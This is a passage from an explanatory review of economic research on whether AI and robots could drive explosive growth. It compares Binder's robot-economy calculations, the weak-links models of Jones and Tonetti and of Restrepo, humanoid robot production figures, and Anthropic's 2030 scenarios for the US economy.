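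More saving would not speed this up much, because above a saving rate of about 70%, the limit is how fast the machinery and construction industries can expand. Stripping existing buildings for parts would not help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of what a growing economy could spare is housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for building factories. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large part of it, they would save a few months at most.

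The model calculates the best possible route, as if a planner knew from the first day what every industry would need. Real investors would take time to notice the opportunity, and the first automated construction projects would probably go slowly. But AI companies and robot makers may already have shifted a good deal of industry in this direction before full automation arrives. Binder leaves out both the delays and the head start because nobody knows how large they are. Binder also expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors compete with everyone else for machinery and builders, and thinks factories might hire more people during the boom.

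Wartime production is the closest thing to a precedent. Denain and Rivière report that US output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold before the war, and that US tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year. Industries can therefore grow much faster than Binder's economy, but these two did so by taking workers, steel and car factories from the rest of the economy. An economy growing as a whole can do this only during the transition, and afterwards it has to make everything it uses.

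### Production methods designed for machines

The calculation so far assumes that every industry uses its 2017 methods, with robots replacing workers. Binder considers this conservative, because firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. With robots, labour would be cheap and capital expensive. A machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, since for almost all of its useful life it would be a negligible part of the capital stock.

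Binder calculated how much faster industries would grow if they changed their methods but used only technology that exists or has existed. The central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The best-supported gain comes from removing things that industry has only because it employs people, such as offices, payroll departments and the cabs on trucks. Removing these and cutting construction times to the fastest already achieved gives a rate of 0.88. Binder then adds three less certain changes. Average plants could catch up part of the way with the best ones, equipment could be cheaper and less durable, and factories could use more robots and less specialised machinery. All four changes together raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

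Binder gets higher figures from old input-output tables. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have reproduced its capital more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. Since 1947, manufacturers have mostly progressed by giving fewer workers more and better machines, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. If robots made labour cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment might be a better investment than one with five workers and far more machinery. Binder identified 97 products similar enough to compare across years. For each one, the model uses the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Together with most of the other changes, this gives rates of 1.69 to 1.84.

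These estimates are much weaker than the 2017 calculation. Binder can compare physical quantities, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, for only some of the 97 products. The rest rely on price indices that must adjust for decades of changes in quality. If the model uses old methods only for the most comparable products and removes the human overhead, the rate is 1.12. The limits on how far equipment could become cheaper and less durable are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The direction of the effect is convincing, because a robot economy would have no reason to keep methods designed around expensive workers. The estimated size is much less convincing, but a doubling time of about a year doesn't depend on it.

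### Two rougher estimates

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar used two short calculations to reach their own estimate of about a year. Both assume plenty of cheap AI to control today's machines.

One estimate, by Davidson and Hadshar, compares manufacturers' yearly output with their physical capital. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. If all of that value could become new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Building factories quickly costs extra, and the calculation leaves out labour, which Davidson and Hadshar put at very roughly half of production costs. But factories could run day and night, and they think better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less. The main weakness is that the $5.4 trillion covers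 only manufacturers' own capital. It excludes the mines, power stations and roads that would have to expand for factories to keep doubling, all of which Binder's tables include.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for another one. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for another robot in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then correct for the cost of factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's cost is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, each year's growth needs new factories, and the charge rises about tenfold. This raises the doubling time to between one and two years, though cheaper AI labour in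 robot production could reduce it to about one year.

For the same reason, Binder's six-week payback time for robots does not imply that the economy could double in six weeks. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and most of the capital that has to double is not robots.

Davidson and Hadshar trust the second estimate less than the first, and they give it as on the order of a year in their main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker support than it seems, because they credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, with suggesting the comparison of factory output and capital. Binder's calculation is a much more detailed version of the same idea, so an error in the idea would affect both.

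### Whether chips would hold everything up

Data centres take up only half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so chips seem unlikely to limit its growth. Some readers of the calculation argued that they still could, because chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times, and extra spending may not be enough to double its output every year. Chips could then become the bottleneck, perhaps by the economy's fourth doubling if not its first.

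Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry in advance. This works once the economy is growing steadily, since construction of each year's chip plants can start early enough. It works less well during the transition, when demand jumps before the plants to meet it exist. Using older kinds of chips might solve this, since they are easier to make in large numbers than the most advanced ones.

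The input-output table can't show whether chips would be a bottleneck. It assumes that more of the same inputs will always produce more chips, and it would not reveal a shortage of one specialised machine or of engineers who know how to run it. Binder has said that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in the data, but has not yet studied this in detail.

Much again depends on how much computing each worker needs. At Binder's central estimate, a billion machine workers would need about 7.7 million servers with some 62 million AI chips, a large but conceivable order for the chip industry. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing, they would need more than 6 billion chips, and chip production would probably limit how fast the number of machine workers could grow for years. A good measurement of how much computing AI needs to run a factory robot would reduce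 this uncertainty more than further work on the tables.

### Robots as they stand in late 2026

The calculation starts from the point when robots can do the work, which they can't yet. Readers can check whether the industry is moving towards Binder's prices and quantities.

Small humanoids already cost less than $30,000. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. But the price of a robot that cannot replace a worker is a poor guide to the price of one that can. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the cost of today's humanoids at around $100,000, with about 10,000 made a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production would then bring the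 cost down to about $10,000. Reaching Binder's $30,000 would take about a 42-fold increase, to some 420,000 robots a year.

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low level. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000 (东方财富网, 2026, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*). A Chinese industry body's count is much higher, at over 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Counterpoint and the industry body presumably count different machines as humanoids.

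Few of these robots do industrial work. 杨 reports Counterpoint figures for the first half of the year, in which more than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Warehouses took 5% and manufacturing took 13%, or roughly 3,000 robots worldwide in six months. Denain and Rivière therefore doubt that the recent trend, in which humanoid production doubled every six months, is a good guide to the future. Robotic arms do work in factories, and about 570,000 are sold each year, but their production has been doubling only every eight years.

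Tesla's experience shows how hard it can be to start producing humanoid robots. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was still installing its first production lines for Optimus and had not disclosed any verified robots made on them. Elon Musk had predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's own factories by the end of 2025. He told analysts that every part of the robot was new and that no supply chain for it existed.

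Denain and Rivière examined which humanoid parts would run out first. The world makes more than enough cameras, batteries and bearings. The tightest constraint is precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, or fewer if the robots had very dexterous hands. That is just above the 420,000 at which the 80,000 Hours cost curve reaches $30,000. The price could therefore fall to Binder's level before gearboxes ran short, but only if the makers of other machines gave up nearly all of theirs.

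Gearbox production can expand, since it needs neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think that if capable robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, and people still ran the factories, those factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. Binder's transition model has about 20 million robots in the economy in the fourth year, which is ambitious but not far from these figures. Making ten million robots a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build the factories and up to 120,000 to run them.

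## The case for slow acceleration: tasks that machines do not do

The fast growth rates discussed so far apply to economies in which machines can do everything that growth depends on. The case for slow acceleration is that the tasks that still need people could be weak links, holding back output long after machines have taken over most other tasks.

The economist Michael Kremer published an older form of this idea, the O-ring theory, in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that he named it after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The rest of the shuttle, however good, could not make up for a bad seal. Charles Jones of Stanford makes the same point about computers. The machine on an office worker's desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early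 1970s, but the worker is not 100 million times as productive.

### When the slowest task sets the limit

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turned this into a model of automation. Production consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. If machines and workers each spread evenly over their own tasks,

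output = [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

As the automated share of tasks rises, machines spread over more tasks and workers concentrate on fewer. Workers are the scarce input, so their concentration matters more, and automation has much the same effect as making every worker more productive.

The arithmetic is easiest when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/x, where x is how much of each task gets done. Suppose people do one unit of each of 100 tasks, so output is 1. Machines then start doing unlimited amounts of 95 of the tasks for free. For those tasks 1/x falls to zero, and for the other five it is still 1, so the average is 0.05 and output is 20. Making the machines better at the 95 tasks can't raise output further, because they already do unlimited amounts of them.

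This assumes that the people who used to do the 95 tasks do no other work. If they all move to the remaining five, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their burst of automation, x for those tasks is 20, the average falls to 0.0025 and output rises to 400. At an elasticity of 0.3, output is 3.6 if they do no other work and 72 if they move. Output is finite either way, but the difference is large enough to change the argument.

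Jones and Tonetti use the smaller figure when they discuss an economy in which machines never learn 5% of the tasks. Their other short examples also leave out the displaced workers. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 0.9% at 0.3. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it for free, GDP would rise by 18%. If half of all workers had cognitive jobs and all of them moved to physical ones, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, which is still small for a technology that can do all office work, but no longer negligible.

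Aghion and colleagues also offer a reason why two centuries of automation have not sped growth up. In their model, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady indefinitely, with capital earning about a third of income. Whatever machines do becomes cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on work that still needs people, as happened with farming and then manufacturing. William Baumol described this pattern, which economists call cost disease, in 1967. Growth in the model depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and the same limit can prevent explosive growth when AI takes over research.

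### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti try to quantify this. In their model, either a person or a machine can do a given task. A firm switches to the machine once it costs no more than the person, so the firm gains nothing from the switch itself. The gain comes later, because the machine improves every year and the person hardly does.

Official statistics cover output, capital and labour for US private business since 1950, and for several industries. They don't record which tasks machines did. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to work this out from the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that the industry already needed in 1950. They then asked it to judge whether machines did each task in a series of years, using fractions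 for partly automated tasks.

By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, 1.7% of the tasks that people still did shifted to machines each year. The model implies that machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. If machines had kept improving but had done only their 1950 tasks, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. On this account, modern growth has come mainly from handing more tasks to machines that improve quickly.

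Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the ChatGPT measurement is the least reliable part of their work. They called it the "key 'weak link'" in their results in the January 2026 version of their paper, and heroic in the March version. In the March version, they also calculate that if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their central finding would then have almost no support for the economy as a whole, though it would still hold in most individual industries. Even before this adjustment, the March version had lowered the minimum gap across industries from about 5 points to about 3.

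### The simulated future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. They run the model once with machines improving as they have across private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry. These are the March figures:

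| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later on | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | No visible difference for 75 years, then an explosion | Infinite income before 2060 |

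The January version had only the slow case, with output 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version lowered the 2060 gain to 13%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk that Jones gave in May, shows a 15% gain by 2060. The slides also rename the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and show its growth reaching 13% a year. These revisions are small compared with the gap between the two cases, which depends on a single assumption about how fast machines improve.

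The slow case is also less pessimistic than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate how strongly output, research and automation feed back on one another. If this number is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at

population growth × feedback ÷ (1 − feedback).

In the slow case, the feedback is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, so growth would settle at 19% a year, but only after an extremely long time. In January the feedback was above 1. In the fast case, the feedback is about 2, but growth still takes some 40 years to explode because people have to do the last tasks until machines can. The fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which the US economy has not come close to sustaining, so its dates are already too early.

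A rough calculation using Jones and Tonetti's figures shows how much the pace of automation matters. People still do 19% of the tasks in private business. Suppose that this share falls to 5%, that the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and that machine work becomes practically free. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output could rise to about 8.5 times its present level. At the historical pace of automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, this would take 79 years, with average growth of 2.7% a year. If AI automated the same tasks in ten years, growth would average 24% a year.

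So a low elasticity limits the size of the gain, but it does not by itself make growth slow. A reply to the paper, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reports that a later version uses an elasticity of 0.2 and attributes the slow growth almost entirely to that value. This seems to overstate the elasticity's effect, because at 0.2 the same shift would still raise output about sixfold, or 20% a year if it took ten years.

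Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, explains why the model cannot produce a sudden jump of this kind. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks holding them up. The model also has no separate stock of AI workers that investors could expand, and better AI does not speed up AI research in particular. Bayesian Investor adds that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. Coey admits that adding the missing features to the model is much harder than suggesting them. Until somebody does, the simulation is a careful estimate of what happens if AI automates work at rates that past machines have achieved, but it offers little evidence on whether AI will keep to those rates.

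### Evidence that one input cannot replace another

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of substitution between tasks on research on capital and labour. They cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), who surveyed published estimates and arrived at a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025) found about 0.4 to 0.5. These values are all well below 1, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. They do so because firms can hand over whole tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

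Their other evidence is the share of total income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

Some evidence points the other way. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separates information technology and intellectual property from other capital in a group of European countries, and finds that the two together are substitutes for labour, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital is a complement. The study covers other countries and counts intellectual property as well as hardware, so it doesn't directly contradict the falling share of computers. But it suggests that an average over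 all capital, most of it buildings and ordinary equipment, may be a poor guide to AI.

Single occupations show the same effect. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects the opposite for ride-hailing drivers, since a self-driving car takes over the whole job. Even that change has been slow. Self-driving cars completed a well-known desert race in 2005, more than twenty years ago.

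These estimates, even if accurate, cannot show what happens once machines can do every task. For example, a workshop might have 100 machines and 100 workers, and need equal amounts of two tasks, one done by machines and the other by people. Adding 100 machines would not raise output, so an economist would correctly find an elasticity of substitution of zero between capital and labour. But if somebody invented a robot that could do the workers' task, adding 100 machines and 100 robots would double output. The two tasks would be no easier to substitute for each other, but capital could now do both.

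In Jones and Tonetti's model too, growth explodes at any elasticity of substitution between tasks if machines can do every task, because the model becomes an AK model with ever better machines. Low estimates of this elasticity are good evidence that the remaining human tasks will limit growth for as long as they remain, but they don't show how long that will be.

### Moving people to the tasks that remain

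Binder thinks that a few tasks that machines do not do would matter little, because everyone freed from other work could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it required more workers. This assumes an elasticity of zero, the most pessimistic value possible, so Binder appears to be cautious.

Binder's figure is right if people keep a twentieth of the tasks they do now. But if they keep a twentieth of all tasks, and already do only 19% of them, as ChatGPT estimated, the number of workers on each remaining task can rise only 3.8-fold. Workers also can't switch freely. A country with too few electricians and too many accountants would need years to retrain the accountants, and some would never be good at the new work. And an economy that doubles every year grows 20-fold in a little over four years. Binder expects machines to have learned the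 last tasks by then, which is plausible but is the point in dispute.

This reply weakens the short examples that leave out displaced workers, such as the 18% gain from automating all cognitive work. It is less effective against the simulation, in which people already move to the remaining tasks and growth is slow because machines take over tasks slowly.

### Whether the remaining tasks are essential

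In Jones and Tonetti's formula, any elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 makes every task essential. Unlimited steel, electricity and robots could raise output only so far if the number of kindergarten teachers stayed the same. Restrepo counts only bottleneck work as essential. The rest, which Restrepo calls supplementary, can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and, Restrepo suspects, the work of academic economists.

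Jones and Tonetti name five tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Most of these are valuable, but industrial production doesn't seem to depend on them. Rewiring is the most likely to be essential, but engineers could design new factories that robots could easily wire. As everything else got cheaper, the amount people spent on human services would affect GDP, but it wouldn't limit how many machines an economy could build.

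Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, show that output can grow without limit as long as AI can do some set of tasks sufficient for growth, even if it can't do the rest. This makes fast growth easier to reach than if AI had to do every task. They doubt that AI could ever replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement, but they think this may not matter for growth. Restrepo goes further and questions how much the human touch is worth, arguing that if a system matched the world's best therapists and was available at any hour, few patients would insist on a person instead, though the system might be expensive.

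The distinction helps less with clearly essential work, such as Restrepo's examples of feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, making decisions and keeping order. Restrepo's growth result depends on the assumption that machines can do this work at some finite cost.

### Whether physical work stays expensive

The assumption looks weakest for physical work. People find walking and handling objects easy and advanced mathematics hard, but the reverse has tended to be true for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed this out in the 1980s, and it became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to Restrepo's model by making physical tasks much more expensive to automate than cognitive ones, and some of them impossible.

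In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes 10^21 calculations, ten million times as many as an hour of cognitive work. If the world's AI computing grows by 22% a year, as the example assumes, machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after 92. But the example treats 10^22 calculations as the world's capacity per year, while the estimate it uses is per second. It also assumes a workforce of only 500,000 people. Correcting the capacity and assuming a billion workers cuts the wait for physical work to about 44 years. If an hour of work also took only as much computing as Binder assumes, the wait would be about 16 years. The example therefore does not support any particular date, but it does show that machines could plausibly take over physical work well after cognitive work.

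Growth could exceed today's rate even with a permanent physical bottleneck. In Bara's model with an elasticity of 1, and with physical and cognitive work equally important, output growth equals half the growth rate of computing plus half the growth rate of effective human labour. If computing grew by 20% a year, it would add 10 percentage points to yearly output growth. A lower elasticity would eventually remove most of that gain.

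Cost can delay automation even when machines can do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer-vision systems could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of the systems halved every year. They also note that the yearly improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018, although AI chips have kept improving for longer. If costs fall slowly, the economy might never build enough computing for Restrepo's result to apply.

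Binder answers that the difficulty has been controlling machines, not building them. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now use them to operate. This equipment could do skilled work under a competent operator, but it was rarely worth the cost when the operator had to be a person. An AI able to do every remote job, including real-time control and spatial reasoning, would have the skills to run it. Binder also notes that the cost of a given AI ability has been falling rapidly, so even an AI that started out as expensive as a worker would soon be much cheaper.

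The history of remote manipulators is good evidence that mechanical hands and arms are not the main obstacle to automating jobs that people can already do by remote control. It is weaker evidence for work on crowded building sites, or for repairs that nobody has done remotely. The study of computer vision covers only systems for particular tasks, whereas a robot that could learn many jobs would spread its development cost over all of them.

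### Observations that would settle the dispute

For a long time, GDP would be a poor test of whether machines can eventually do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth is almost the same for 75 years either way. Even if machines took over the last tasks rapidly, they could start in industries too small to affect total GDP.

The arrival date of general-purpose robots would be more informative. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and calculates that the slow case implies they will arrive in the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to this difference. If robots could rewire an old building or repair an unfamiliar machine by the early 2030s, for less than a person's wage, that would show that past rates of automation were a bad guide to future ones. If robots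 still could not do such work in 2040 after heavy investment, Jones and Tonetti's slow case would be much more plausible.

The most direct measurement would be the number of human hours needed to make a robot, a power station or a tonne of steel, including the hours worked at every supplier. If weak links dominate, these hours will fall for a while and then level off, and wages for the remaining tasks will make up a growing share of the cost. If Binder is right, those high wages will lead firms to automate the remaining tasks too, and the hours will keep falling towards zero. Data from individual mines and factories could provide early evidence, if they include maintenance crews and outside contractors as well as production-line workers.

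## The case against double-digit growth in the next fifteen years

The economists Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they show that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce double-digit growth within a few years. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, but they make no claim about later dates such as 2080 or 2100.

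Moll and Imas are answering predictions from people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take Douglas's prediction to mean growth of 100% a year, which may be uncharitable, since two doublings in ten years would require only 15% a year.

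Moll and Imas first argue that people should consider how rich they expect to be before they predict a growth rate. They think most people would then predict much slower growth. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years, but a hundred times as rich in thirty. Growth would also have to climb from today's 2%, so reaching the tenfold increase in fifteen years would require more than 16.6% a year later on. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average almost 25% a year for the next ten.

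This check is useful against predictions of fifteen years of rapid growth, but much less useful against predictions of a burst near the end of the period. Twelve years of growth at 2% followed by three at 15% would leave people 1.9 times as rich, which sounds unremarkable even though growth ended well into double digits.

Moll and Imas then list five assumptions behind predictions of double-digit growth:

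- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, instead of moving their money to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

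Skeptics argue that all five conditions for double-digit growth must hold. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. But they are probably not independent, since AI that could automate research would also be good at automating other work, and fast growth would encourage firms to invest. The five conditions are also probably not all necessary, since one of Anthropic's own scenarios reaches 15% growth with almost no help from faster research.

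### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, calculates how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. Anton Korinek also wrote the review of growth theory with Trammell, and Charles Jones built the weak-links model with Tonetti, so the two main authors come from different sides of the debate.

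The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers, and AI can automate their tasks or help people do them. AI has no direct effect on the other occupations, such as construction. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the work that AI does not do limits the gains. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other work, often in unfamiliar occupations, and unemployment rises while they search.

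The gains depend mainly on how many tasks AI can affect, how much of that work people actually do with AI, and how much more productive it makes them. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of that work, and the productivity gain is 0.45 in natural logarithms, or 57%. Labour earns 60% of income, so productivity across the economy rises by about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%.

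GDP rises by 8.3%, mostly because AI makes capital more profitable and the economy builds more of it.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
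| Growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and think that none can yet be ruled out. Peter McCrory, a co-author, calls them "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 US adults, whose typical answers about AI imply growth of 5.3% in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures public expectations, which are weak evidence about what will happen.

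The growth rates in the table are continuously compounded, so 15.4% means GDP is 16.6% higher than a year earlier. Faster research contributes very little to this growth. In the extreme scenario, AI makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research and extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also takes progress in AI as given, though that progress might depend on AI research done by AI.

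The extreme scenario needs 56% more capital than the economy would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what its owners can charge for its use. They admit that this is more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide, but argue that AI mostly needs computers, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. When they instead assume that the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, rather than 32%. When they assume that investors supply unlimited capital at today's return, it is 43% higher.

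Korinek and colleagues do not give growth rates for these variants. If AI's contribution to growth shrank in the same proportion as its effect on GDP, scarce capital would reduce growth in the last year from 15% to about 11%, which is barely double-digit. The check also leaves out the possibility that investors might demand a much higher return, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Korinek and colleagues plan to add this to a later version.

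The paper's projections stop at 2030 largely because its model has no robots. The model's equations can still roughly indicate whether AI could sustain 10% growth for fifteen years through cognitive work alone. Output would have to reach 4.2 times its present level, compared with 1.35 times at 2% growth, so AI would have to roughly triple what output would otherwise be. If AI eventually did all cognitive work with the productivity gain of the extreme scenario, and everyone it displaced found another job, output would be about 3.6 times its level without AI if capital were unlimited, but only about 2.4 times with the paper's usual supply of capital. Fifteen years of double-digit growth would therefore take almost complete automation of cognitive work, plus either abundant capital or AI that kept improving after 2030, though capable robots would make it much easier.

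### How quickly firms adopt AI

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of that work, so only about 1.4% of all work was done with AI. To reach 30% by the start of 2030, this share would have to double every nine or ten months. Most of the increase would have to come from wider use, and a smaller part from AI becoming able to do more. Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even if AI "can do amazing things", it has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

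Double-digit growth within fifteen years would require AI to spread much faster than past technologies did. Rinehart (2024) notes in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* that electricity took about 50 years. In the Clark Center's poll of economists, *AI and Growth*, Daron Acemoglu wrote that AI applications still have to be perfected and then adopted in complex organisations, which takes time. Korinek and colleagues report that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when larger firms are given more weight. Many of those firms used it for only a few tasks. The Clark Center elsewhere cites figures showing that only about a third of companies had begun to scale up their AI programmes, and that most were still experimenting or running pilots.

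The speed of adoption matters most if AI brings a large one-time gain. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but not once everyone had it. As with the burst of automation described earlier, slower adoption would spread the gain over more years. A tenfold gain would add about 26% a year to output over ten years, but less than 5% over fifty.

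Supporters of explosive growth reply that slow adoption would delay it, not prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that they do not decisively rule out explosive growth. Their estimate covers the whole century, as does Davidson's, so Moll and Imas could be right about the next fifteen years without contradicting either. Erdil himself argues, in an essay quoted in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, that AI will take decades to arrive, but that growth could still become self-reinforcing as the economy automates broadly and reinvests what it makes.

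Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* supports this reply with a model called GATE. Growth in the model can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% at between 50% and 70% automation. The 20% figure is not far from the extreme scenario, where growth is 15% with AI doing 30% of the work. Epoch AI does not say when the economy would reach those levels.

The reply is right if automation eventually produces machines that can build more machines, because such an economy could grow quickly even if it took fifty years to get there. It fails if AI is more like the light bulb, because a single gain spread over fifty years never produces fast growth. The history of adoption may also be a poor guide to a machine sector that builds its own factories. Electricity spread slowly partly because existing factories had to reorganise around it. New automated firms would not have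 to wait for older competitors to change, though they would still need sites, permits and customers.

### Damage from cyberattacks

AI can make criminals more productive as well as firms, and Moll and Imas count serious cyber damage among the things that could prevent rapid growth. Insurance prices may offer early signs of it. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, reports from the ratings agency Moody's that cyber insurance is getting cheaper even as AI speeds up attacks. Insurers could be lowering prices because they expect modest losses, or just because they are competing hard for customers. Recamara also reports that some of the risk is moving into ordinary property and casualty policies that weren't priced for it. In *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane 2026), the insurance chief executive Jim Williamson is less worried. He thinks the media exaggerate the danger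 and that defenders have the advantage.

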